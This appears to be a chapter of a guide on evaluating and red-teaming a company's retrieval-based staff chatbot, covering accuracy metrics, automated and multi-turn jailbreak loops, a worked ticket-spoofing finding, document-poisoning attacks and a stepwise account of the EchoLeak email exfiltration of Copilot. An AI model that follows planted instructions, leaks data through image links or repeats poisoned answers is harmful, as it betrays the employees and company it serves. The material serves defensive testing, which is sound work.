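faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the reply

The reply scores 3/4 for faithfulness. It would also score 3/4 for correctness, but for a different set of three claims. An answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong, or it can be correct but unfaithful because the model relied on its own knowledge.

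Neither score takes account of omissions. For that, an expert lists the facts that a good answer must include, here the 20 weeks, the full salary, the twelve weeks' notice and the rule that employees qualify only after six months. The reply has two of the four. One way to combine accuracy and completeness is the harmonic mean:

answer correctness = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the reply's claims that are correct (0.75), and R is the share of essential facts that the reply includes (0.5), so the result is 0.6. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), on a competition between RAG systems, also uses a harmonic mean of two measures for correctness. But 0.6 is too high for this reply, because it omits the six-month rule, under which the employee doesn't qualify at all. For the staff chatbot, it makes more sense to count an answer as correct only if it includes every essential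 fact and makes no false claim.

Citations need their own scores, since the chatbot names its sources and employees may check them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues define these scores in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST. Its assessors check the first citation in each sentence and award 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none:

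citation precision = total support / number of citations checked

citation recall = total support / number of sentences

If each claim above is one sentence, and the first three cite passages that fully support them, citation recall is 3/4 and citation precision is 3/3, even though the notice period is out of date.

The TREC results show that a system can cite its sources accurately and still omit most of the essential facts. The entry with the best citation precision, 0.84, included only 6% of those facts, the lowest share of the 20 entries that human assessors marked for completeness. The most complete entry included 39% and had a citation precision of 0.36. A company that chose between these two systems on citation scores alone would pick the less complete one.

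### Scoring refusals to answer

For questions that the documents cannot answer, the main score is

correct abstention rate = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

A chatbot could reach 100% by declining every question, so *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports this rate together with the share of answerable questions the model attempts and the accuracy of its answers.

Testers have to define what counts as declining to answer. *MARO* (2026) has a separate category for replies that decline and then answer anyway, such as "The documents don't mention sabbaticals, but you can usually take three months." *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) instructs its model judge to count a reply as a refusal if it states that it cannot answer from the documents or admits limited knowledge. A judge could count the sabbatical reply as a refusal under that definition, even though an employee might act on the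 three months. *DeclineCraft* separates admissions of ignorance from replies that deny the premise of the question. A reply of the second kind, such as "The company does not offer sabbaticals," makes a claim about company policy that the absence of a document doesn't prove.

### Finding the faulty step

When an answer is wrong, testers first look up the needed passage in the document store. If it isn't there, the software failed to copy or index it. If it is there, they check the retriever's results, then the reranker's, then the final prompt. The passage may also be missing because the access rules correctly excluded it. In that case, the test set entry is wrong for that employee's role.

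The next step is to put the right passage into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, retrieval was at fault. If it stays wrong, the model misread the passage, the passage is unclear or the expert made a mistake. Testers should replace one of the retrieved passages and leave the others in place, because answering from the right passage alone is easier than answering in ordinary use. One TREC task applies the same principle to whole systems by giving every team the same list of passages, so differences in the answers come from how each system uses them.

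*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) compares the two conditions on questions about regulations that change over time. Models scored 4 to 12 percentage points higher when they received the right documents in full than when they received only retrieved clauses. When asked to put events in order, GPT-5 scored 66% with the full documents and 31% with retrieval. Even with everything it needed in the prompt, it got about a third of the answers wrong, and improving the retriever would not fix those errors.

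*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Testers can use this definition to check automatically whether a prompt contained enough information. They can apply it to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, the old wiki notes would count as sufficient even though they give the wrong notice period.

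*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on the same question under four conditions: good passages, degraded passages, no passage containing the answer, and a passage containing a false answer. Each prompt has five passages, so prompt length does not explain the differences between conditions. The first three conditions belong in a baseline, and the fourth is close to an attack with deliberately false documents.

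### Diagnosing 200 results

Suppose the company tests its chatbot with 160 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions, and each answerable question needs one passage. These are the results:

| Questions | Number | Correct answer | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, passage retrieved | 136 | 122 | 14 declined or wrong |
| Answerable, passage missed | 24 | 3 | 6 declined, 15 wrong |
| Unanswerable | 40 | None possible from the documents | 28 declined, 12 answered anyway |

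The retriever finds the needed passage for 136 of the 160 answerable questions, or 85%. When it does, the model answers correctly 90% of the time. Overall, the model answers 125 of the 160 correctly, or 78%.

Retrieval is the largest source of failure. Of the 35 unsuccessful answers, 21 come from the 24 questions with a missing passage. If the retriever found every passage and the model still used 90% of them correctly, the number of successful answers would rise from 125 to about 144. If the retriever stayed the same and the model made no mistakes with the passages it received, the number would rise to 139.

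The chatbot also answers too readily when it lacks the information. It answered 12 of the 40 unanswerable questions, a correct abstention rate of 70%. When the retriever missed a passage, the chatbot declined in only 6 of 24 cases (25%). The difference is too large to attribute to chance. It is probably because a failed search for an existing rule still returns passages on the same subject, which look like an answer, whereas a question about sabbaticals returns little of use. Across both groups, the chatbot gave 27 wrong or unsupported answers in 64 cases. These are more likely to harm employees than the six unnecessary refusals, because a refusal at least sends employees to the personnel department.

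The three correct answers given without the needed passage are also worth checking. Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. In some cases the model could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, in some it relied on its training, and in others the automatic rater was mistaken. The staff chatbot's testers can ask the three questions again with retrieval off. If the answers are still correct, they probably come from general leave law in the model's training data, and the model may keep giving them after the company changes its own rule.

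The chatbot could decline to answer whenever an automatic rater rates the context insufficient. A perfect rater would block all 27 bad answers, but also the three correct ones. The best rater in Joren and colleagues' study was 93% accurate on 115 examples labelled by people, and it wrongly rejected about 6.5% of sufficient contexts. At that rate, it would also block about 8 of the chatbot's 122 correct answers. When Joren and colleagues combined the rater with the model's estimate of its confidence, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2 to 10% for some models.

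The company should first find out why the software missed the 24 passages, since many may share a cause, such as a folder that was never indexed. For the 14 failures in which the passage was present, testers can remove the other passages and ask again. If the chatbot then answers correctly, the other text probably distracted it. After that, the company can adjust the instructions on when to decline and rerun all 200 questions, because a more cautious chatbot may also decline questions it used to answer correctly.

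### How well automatic scores agree with people

Later automatic scoring methods followed the approach of three earlier tools. RAGAS used a language model to score faithfulness and relevance without an expert-written answer for comparison. ARES added about 150 human labels per subject to calibrate its model judges, and RAGChecker broke answers into claims to separate retrieval faults from generation faults. Researchers have since tested such scores against human judgement on a larger scale.

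Automatic scores are good at ranking systems but much worse at judging single answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied 45 entries from TREC 2024. NIST assessors listed the facts a good answer should contain and checked each answer for them, and GPT-4o did both jobs separately. The human and automatic rankings of the systems agreed closely (τ = 0.89) when the assessors edited lists that a model had drafted, and less closely (τ = 0.73) when they wrote the lists themselves. For rankings on a single question, the average τ was only 0.36 to 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method is inadequate for finding out what went wrong with individual answers.

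Agreement on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when assessors edited the lists and GPT-4o did only the checking. An assessor took about two and a half hours per question to write a list and about one hour to edit a draft. Most questions about a staff handbook need far fewer facts than TREC's broad research questions, so a personnel expert could probably write the lists once and have a model check every new version of the chatbot against them.

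Automatic judges can also give scores that are too high. In TREC 2025, an open model from OpenAI ranked the systems' citations in much the same order as the assessors did but gave almost every system a higher score. One system had a citation precision of 0.41 according to the assessors and 0.68 according to the model. If the company required 0.6 for release, that system would pass with the model as judge but fail with the assessors. The company therefore has to set the threshold with the judge it will use, and correct for that judge's errors.

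The human labels have errors too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared about 11,000 human judgements of citations with GPT-4o's. The two matched in 56% of cases when people worked from scratch and 72% when they saw the model's verdict first, so some of the extra agreement may come from deference to the model. Another person then rechecked 537 disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. The sample contained only disagreements, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same topic. People overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage, and some may have relied on what they already knew. A personnel expert could easily do the same, approving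 a citation because the claim is true even though the cited page doesn't contain it.

Smaller studies show how a check of the judge can go wrong. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from a working RAG system. Nearly all their ratings were close to the maximum, averaging 4.78 out of 5, so a standard measure of agreement between the raters came out near zero. Their average ratings correlated moderately (0.59) with the automatic judge's. A sample with so few bad answers can't show whether the judge would notice one.

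In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers. Their scores correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.96) and well with RAGAS (above 0.77). However, according to the paper, 50 answers are too few to confirm its ranking of 122 versions of a RAG pipeline.

Brabant's two raters also agreed well, with a correlation of 0.85. RAGChecker's scores correlated strongly with their ratings of the answers. Faithfulness scores correlated only weakly, as expected, because they are calculated without the expert answer. Brabant warns against overinterpreting the high correlations, because the study tested only one system. A score that reflected only how easy each question was would also correlate with the ratings, since easy questions get better answers, but it would be useless for comparing systems. To rule this out, the company can have people compare two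 chatbot versions' answers to the same questions and check whether the answers they prefer also get higher automatic scores.

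## Attacking the whole application

Once the staff chatbot handles ordinary questions reasonably well, the testers can try to make it fail. They first send the model many ready-made attacks, then use the results to write attacks for this application, and finally run the promising ones all the way from the chat window to the help desk.

### The order of the attacks

OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual divides a test into eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, version 1.0 was a draft open for public comment in July 2026. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists version 1.0 without marking it as final, so a contract that cites the manual should give the version and date.

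| Phase | Work on the staff chatbot |
|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Agree on the goals, the testers and the rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Find out what an employee could learn about the model and its filters from the chat window |
| Surface mapping | Mark every point where someone can reach or influence the application, and match known attacks to each |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks |
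| Persistence and escalation | Check whether an attack outlasts the conversation or leads to actions the employee may not take |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Establish which data and systems a successful attack exposed |
| Evaluation and reporting | Calculate success rates and write up the findings |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Turn each confirmed attack into a stored test and a monitoring rule |

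The company has already finished the first phase and most of the third. The second phase matters more to outsiders, who may have to guess the model family from how it refuses requests. The fifth phase is easy to overlook, but an attack can persist in a wiki page or an open help desk ticket even if the chatbot remembers nothing between conversations.

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes the attacks in more detail in steps 8 to 10 of its guide. Step 8 has three parts. In the first, testers send the model many generic attack prompts, mostly with automated tools, to learn which techniques it resists poorly. In the second, they start from a harmful output and work backwards to an input that might produce it. They then write a procedure with the exact inputs, settings and order of actions, so that someone else can repeat it. In the third, they run the procedures against the whole application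 and revise the inputs based on the results. They also repeat some inputs unchanged, because the model's replies vary.

For the staff chatbot, the first part might show that the model resists encoded instructions but follows instructions that come with a plausible story. That weakness alone harms nobody. In the second part, a tester uses this weakness by writing a story about a colleague who is locked out and needs a password reset. In the third part, the tester checks whether a ticket arrives at the help desk.

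### The automated loop

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes the usual arrangement: one model generates attacks, the target responds, and an evaluator decides whether each attack worked. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) adds that more sophisticated methods use those verdicts to improve the attacker. Applied to the help desk tool, the loop would run like this:

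1. A tester gives the attack generator a goal, such as opening a ticket in a colleague's name, and its limits, such as an ordinary employee's account and typed messages only.
2. The generator writes a message.
3. The testing tool sends the message to the chatbot and collects the reply and any tool calls.
4. A judge compares the result with the written criteria for success.
5. If the attack failed, the generator receives the reply and the verdict and writes a new version.
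6. The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. A person then checks each success and repeats it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model built at OpenAI. The model saves a draft attack in a file, tries it on the target, and edits the file using a record of what the target did and feedback from judges. In a test with a different attacking model, revising attacks this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was largest when the attacker could make many attempts.

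An automated attacker may also succeed by altering parts of the target's work that no realistic attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues found many ways this could happen, so they check every attack automatically and give no reward for invalid ones. A generator with broad access to the company's staging system might similarly succeed by editing the chatbot's standing instructions. Wallace and colleagues also reward the target for completing its original task as well as for resisting attacks, since it could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

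A generator can also keep finding the same flaw. In one comparison in *AutoPI* (2026), one method found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities as another, but their success rates did not show this difference. The company should therefore group successful attacks by technique before counting them, so that fifty rewordings of the locked-out colleague attack count as one finding.

### What the tools leave to people

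Three open-source tools implement different amounts of this loop. PyRIT, Microsoft's framework, is a set of components that testers assemble in Python. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it includes sets of prompts, converters that rewrite them (for example, by encoding them), attack strategies and scorers. Two of the strategies, PAIR and TAP, have a model revise its prompt after each failure. TAP explores several revisions at once and drops the weak ones.

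NVIDIA's scanner garak is better suited to the first part of step 8. Its probes send mostly prepared prompts, and its detectors check the replies for signs of failure. It can test a model within minutes of installation, but it doesn't account for what a help desk ticket can do.

Promptfoo generates attacks from a description of the application. Its plugins cover different kinds of harm, its strategies rewrite the attacks or extend them into conversations, and its graders judge the results. Promptfoo advises users to involve colleagues who can tell a real risk from harmless variation, and to give the graders examples of outputs that should pass or fail. For the staff chatbot, one failing example would be a reply confirming a ticket in someone else's name.

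With all three tools, people still have to choose the harms, define success and verify the results. Their instructions to the attacker also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared instructions from earlier exercises and found that those for human testers were usually specific to a field and drew on the testers' expertise. Instructions for AI agents tended to describe harm in general terms, and some just told the agent to act as an expert. A company would probably get better attacks by explaining to the generator how its help desk identifies callers than by telling it to act as a world-class hacker.

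### Attacks that take several turns

The loop above can start a new conversation for every attempt, so the attacker learns from earlier failures that are not in the chatbot's context. A multi-turn attack stays in one conversation, so the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

Multi-turn conversations help an attacker split a request that the model would refuse into steps that look harmless. An employee who wants legal advice might ask what the handbook says about dismissal, then how the rule would apply to an imaginary colleague, and finally whether the colleague would win. A filter that examines one message at a time may flag none of them. Crescendo, a strategy available in PyRIT, escalates gradually in this way. NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber technique prompts the model to refer back to its own replies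 until its safeguards weaken. Bullwinkel and colleagues call multi-turn strategies highly effective against a wide range of models, but give no success rates.

Retrieval is another reason to test whole conversations. Many applications use the previous messages to rewrite the latest question before searching, so "What about for managers?" can retrieve different passages depending on what came before. Tests that send only single prompts never exercise this rewriting step.

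### People and machines compared

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players at 30 challenges, many of which involved making a chatbot reveal a secret. When players used any automation on a challenge, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% when they used only automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work.

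These figures don't show that an automated attempt is better than a manual one. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8, so much of the difference may come from making more attempts. Players also chose when to automate, and those who could write a script may already have been more skilled. Successful players took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but Mulla and colleagues point out that few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes.

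Two of the winning attacks show the strengths of manual and automated testing. In one challenge, a person obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. In another, an automated session needed 614 attempts to get the contents of a hidden database table. The reply that revealed the table began with a statement that the request was not permitted, so a judge that checked only for a refusal would have recorded the leak as a successful defence.

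Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to hijack AI agents through the content the agents read. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human competitors, although its training had not included these goals and environments. The best automated attackers now find more working attacks than people do when the goal is clearly defined and success can be judged reliably.

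Human attackers are also expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours trying to hijack AI agents, which cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model. That comes to about 20 strategies an hour and about $52 for each one that worked.

Most companies will use people and models together. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared penetration testers who could use an LLM with testers who couldn't, in 20 matched pairs. Testers with an LLM averaged 15.3 findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. The LLM users had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the pairs. They also reported more findings rated high or critical, averaging 9.4 compared with 4.1, although these made up a smaller share of their findings than of the other group's.

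However, the group without LLMs found 16 problems that nobody in the other group found, ten of them rated high and one critical. Chance may explain some of the difference, since any two groups of 20 will miss different things. People who use the same assistant may also tend to look in the same places. The company could have one tester attack the chatbot without an LLM's help for the first day or two.

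### Why the model's own results are not enough

Retrieval makes many models less safe, and An and colleagues found that it can also change which harms need testing. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies in 7 of 16 categories of harm without documents and in all 16 with them. A company that tested the application only for the original seven would have skipped nine categories that needed testing.

The size of the effect depended on the model. When the retrieved documents were safe, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without retrieval. A single document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse. Testers should therefore use the same number of documents as the finished application.

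Some models only appeared safe. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe replies with retrieval, but it was bad at reading the documents and also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them. If a company replaced such a model with a more capable one, this accidental protection would disappear.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a similar problem in their later study of five open models. When the documents were irrelevant, many refusals were due to missing information rather than the harmfulness of the request. When a document contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.3% of the harmful questions correctly, up from 6.4% without documents. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share rose from 15.9% to 82.9%. Testers who see the chatbot decline a harmful request should therefore check the reason, because a chatbot that declines only for lack of information may answer once someone adds a document containing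 it.

The two studies differ on whether a model's safety results without retrieval help a company choose between models. An and colleagues found that the safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval. In the later study, Phi-4-14B was the safest model with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when the documents contained the answer. The company can use published results to shortlist models, then test them with its own documents.

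Attacks developed on the model alone often stop working once the application adds documents. To test this, An and colleagues took 50 harmful questions that Llama-3-8B refused and used two methods, five times per question, to compute a string of text that would make it answer. The strings worked better when computed with the documents in the prompt, but this improvement did not hold when the finished attacks went through the retriever, because the added text changed the search query and the retriever returned different documents. A tester who develops an attack on a fixed prompt has to run it through the live retriever before reporting a success.

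### Simple attacks and ordinary software flaws

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internals, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them. Their paper doesn't report success rates for each technique, and developers have since trained models against many known attacks, so the advice can help testers decide where to start but doesn't predict what will work.

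Some of the most serious flaws were outside the model. In one operation, the team scanned the services behind an application that used generative AI to process videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. This version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. The testers uploaded a malicious playlist file and checked the responses for details of internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

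That attack did not require tricking a model, and no set of prompts would have revealed the flaw. The staff chatbot has a similar component, the software that extracts text from files on the shared drive. Its testers should check whether that software is up to date, how it handles a malformed file and whether it can connect to other internal systems.

### Outputs, tools and costs

The chat page may turn the model's text into links, images and formatting. If it loads images from any address, an attacker can get the model to write an image address that contains part of the conversation. The employee's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, even if the employee clicks nothing. To test this safely, the team asks the chatbot to display an image from a server they control and checks whether the server receives a request. They also put a harmless formatting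 tag in a ticket. The help desk's screen should show the tag as plain text. If the screen applies the formatting, it might also run a malicious script.

For each tool call, testers compare what the employee asked for, what the model sent to the tool and what the tool did. They then call the tool directly, using the same employee's sign-in but without the model. If the tool carries out a request that the employee has no right to make, the model is the only protection against such requests. Testers also check for accidents, such as duplicate tickets when an employee repeats a request because the first reply was slow.

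The Japan AI Safety Institute's risk table links excessive resource use to missing limits on tokens and on repeated processing, and to poor monitoring of usage and costs. The rules for the staff chatbot forbid denial-of-service attacks, but the testers can still measure one expensive request at a time in staging. They might send a very long question, ask for a very long answer, or make the ticketing tool return an error and count how often the model tries again. The most that attackers could spend in a day is then

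highest daily cost = accounts × requests allowed per account × cost of the most expensive request

Suppose an ordinary question costs 1 cent, the most expensive request costs 40 cents, and each employee can send 200 requests a day. One account could cost the company up to $80 a day, and ten stolen accounts up to $800. If nothing limits retries, the company can't calculate these ceilings because the cost of a single request has no known maximum.

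### Records and clean-up

Step 9 of the Japanese guide is to keep records. Automated tools produce their own logs. For manual attacks, the institute suggests a proxy, a program between the tester's browser and the application that captures every input. Testers also take a screenshot of each success. They need to keep the failed attempts too, because they can't calculate a success rate without them. The records contain working attacks and perhaps confidential text, so the company should store them under the same rules as its other confidential documents.

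In step 10, the testers announce that the attacks are over, ask for their temporary accounts to be deleted, and have any relaxed security settings restored. A RAG application needs more cleanup because test pages may remain in the document store after someone deletes the originals. The team should remove the pages and tickets it planted, update the index, and repeat a question that used to retrieve one of them. It should keep a separate copy of the tested build for the retest.

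### One finding from start to finish

One risk scenario for the staff chatbot is that an employee uses it to get a colleague's password reset. The testers first check the tool's normal behaviour by signing in to staging as employee A and asking ten times for a ticket in A's own name. The chatbot opens it correctly every time. They then ask for a ticket in employee B's name in 20 separate conversations, using a single message in each, and the chatbot declines every time.

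The earlier probes showed that the model is weak against plausible stories, so a tester writes a four-message conversation about a locked-out colleague. In 20 new conversations, the chatbot opens a ticket in B's name seven times. Finally, the tester calls the ticketing tool directly from A's account ten times, giving B's name, and the tool accepts every request.

The entry in the report, with invented details, could look like this:

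| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An employee can open a password reset ticket in a colleague's name |
| System | Staging build 14; the annex lists the model version, instructions, settings and date of the document store |
| Actor and access | Employee A, with an ordinary account, who knows B's name |
| Technique | Direct prompt injection over four messages |
| Steps | Sign in as A; start a new conversation; send the four messages in restricted file T-07; open the newest ticket in the staging help desk |
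| Expected result | The chatbot declines, and no ticket in B's name appears |
| Observed result | Ticket in B's name in 7 of 20 conversations, 0 of 20 with a single message, and 10 of 10 direct calls |
| Evidence | All transcripts, tool-call logs, ticket numbers, and screenshots of the successes |
| Weakness | The tool accepts the name it receives without comparing it with the employee's sign-in |
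| Possible impact | A obtains B's new password and opens B's files |
| Not tested | Whether help desk staff check who is asking before they reset a password |
| Suggested fix | The tool takes the name from the sign-in and ignores any name from the model |
| Retest | Repeat the direct calls and the 20 conversations; confirm that employees can still open their own tickets |

The direct calls show that the fault is in the tool. A developer who saw only the conversations might instruct the model never to open tickets for other people. That could reduce the seven successful attacks to one or two, but the tool would still accept any name. The direct call also gives the developer a test that reproduces the fault every time, whereas the attack through conversation works only about a third of the time.

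The testers leave the final severity rating open. The Japan AI Safety Institute separates the testers' report, which establishes the facts, from a final report in which the managers responsible for the system assess the effect on the business. Here, someone has to ask the help desk how its staff handle reset requests. On the institute's scale, feasibility is 3 because the attack needs no special knowledge. Impact is 3 if staff reset the password without checking, and perhaps 2 if they always phone the employee first. The total is 6 or 5, and either score requires a fix in the current system.

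## Testing with poisoned documents and hidden instructions

An attacker can influence the staff chatbot's answers through a wiki page or a support ticket, without opening the chat window. The team plants harmless documents and follows them through the pipeline to find out how much damage such an attack could do. Published attacks show what these documents need to contain and which defences they get past.

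### Getting into the prompt and changing the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted passage to succeed. The retriever must select it for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

Suppose an application puts the five highest-scoring passages in the prompt. For a question about parental leave, the best clean passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71. An attacker plants three more, which score 0.85, 0.84 and 0.80:

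| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted | 0.85 |
| 2 | Planted | 0.84 |
| 3 | Clean | 0.82 |
| 4 | Planted | 0.80 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.79 |

The attacker's passages take three of the five places. The clean passages that scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71 drop out, although nobody edited or deleted them. If one of them held the exception for new employees, the model no longer receives it.

A single planted passage would only have needed to score above 0.71 to get into the prompt. The staff chatbot puts just two passages in its prompt, so there it would have to score above 0.79. But if the chatbot's reranker kept the order in the table, both passages in the prompt would be the attacker's.

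Zou and colleagues tested what happens when planted text meets only one of the conditions. They planted five passages for each question and the application retrieved five, with these results:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| A string computed to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| A false account supporting the wrong answer | 48% | 69% |
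| The question followed by the false account | 96% | 97% |

Copying the question into the passage works because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. This isn't always necessary, since on another set of questions, passages containing only the false account made up 99% of those retrieved, and the attack succeeded every time.

### Five planted passages per question

The 97% in the last row is the best-known result on poisoning. Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a public test set, and chose a wrong answer for each. GPT-4 wrote the false accounts, each about 30 words long. The simulated attacker could not see the document store, the retriever or the model. The store held 2,681,468 clean passages, and the attack still succeeded 95% of the time with a store of 21 million. A large store gives little protection because a planted passage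 competes only with passages close to the question.

The experiment's weak point is that it planted five passages to compete for five places, so the model saw almost nothing else. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 of these questions in an untouched system and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. Five planted passages therefore easily outnumber the genuine ones, but the attacker has to get all five into the store unnoticed. When Zhang and colleagues allowed one planted passage per question, the same attack succeeded 52% to 69% of the time, depending on the model.

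### One document, and questions nobody knows in advance

Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that uses a single passage. The passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information, which exploits a model's tendency to trust recent sources. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three sets of questions and four OpenAI models. The attacker has to know the question and its correct answer, which is easy with a staff chatbot. Any employee can guess that colleagues will ask about parental leave and can read the right answer in the handbook.

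*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which the planted document acknowledges the old answer, invents events that changed it and lists authorities that supposedly accept the new one. These documents succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four small models. Their retrieval rank did not predict their success. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions with the older PoisonedRAG attack and 47% with ToxicRAG, but PoisonedRAG changed at most 46% of answers and ToxicRAG changed at least 86%. The rank figures are rough because they count any planted document, including those meant for other questions.

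The stores in this experiment were also tiny. For Natural Questions, 100 planted documents sat among about 120 clean ones, so nearly half of the store was poisoned. In the largest store, with 9,139 clean passages, the success rate was 61% to 63%. The questions differed too, so store size may not explain the whole drop. Still, the higher figures are a poor guide to what would happen at a company with thousands of pages.

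*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the question. The method starts from a genuine document that the attacker wants to contradict. A language model invents questions that different kinds of readers might ask about it, works them into a natural-looking text, and repeatedly revises the text using a stand-in retriever and model. The researchers tested each poisoned document with a real question that had not been used to create it. They ran 1,000 of these tests on each of three collections.

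Chen and colleagues calculate their success rates only over the cases in which the retriever found the planted document. Multiplying by the retrieval rate gives the share of all questions that received a false answer:

| Collection | Retrieved | False answer if retrieved | False answer overall | Overall, when one document had to falsify every fact in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% | 19% |
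| Financial reports | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% | 17% |
| World events | 100% | 74.8% | 75% | 16% |

The last column shows that broader attacks are harder. One document can often change the answer to one question, even if the attacker has to guess the wording, but it is much less effective at distorting everything the application says on a subject.

In Chen and colleagues' biomedical test, retrieving 20 passages instead of five left the overall rate of false answers at about 60%. More clean text should help outweigh a planted document, and false answers did fall from 78% to 63% when that document was retrieved. But the retriever also found the document more often, 95% of the time instead of 76%, which cancelled out the improvement.

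### Documents that make the application refuse

An attacker may want the chatbot to stop answering. Xu and colleagues list two attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, in which planted text makes the model refuse. The retriever still has to select the text, but the attacker doesn't need a believable false answer, so the generation condition is probably easier to meet.

An attacker could use a wiki page to stop the staff chatbot from answering in several ways. The page could describe questions about leave as legal matters, which the standing instructions tell the model to decline. It could include invented phone numbers and addresses, so that the model repeats them and the application's own filter blocks the reply as a leak of personal data. Or it could contradict the handbook so directly that the model does not choose between them.

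These attacks are hard to notice because a refusal looks like caution. The chatbot's score for declining unanswerable questions might even improve. Testers therefore need questions that the chatbot answered correctly before they planted anything. If it correctly answered 45 of 50 questions about leave before the attack and refuses 27 of those 45 afterwards, the attack has succeeded 60% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, published test sets rarely cover this kind of failure separately, so a company that relies on a ready-made set may never measure it.

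### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files that they can open, much as the staff chatbot does with company documents. In January 2025 the security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, made the flaw public, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, take the attack apart step by step:

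1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the person receiving it. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, it put confidential details into a web address in its reply. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links but missed a less common way of writing them.
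3. The address was that of an image, so the employee's software tried to load it without waiting for a click.
4. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got around it with an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetches pages from other sites on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and reported no known attack on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

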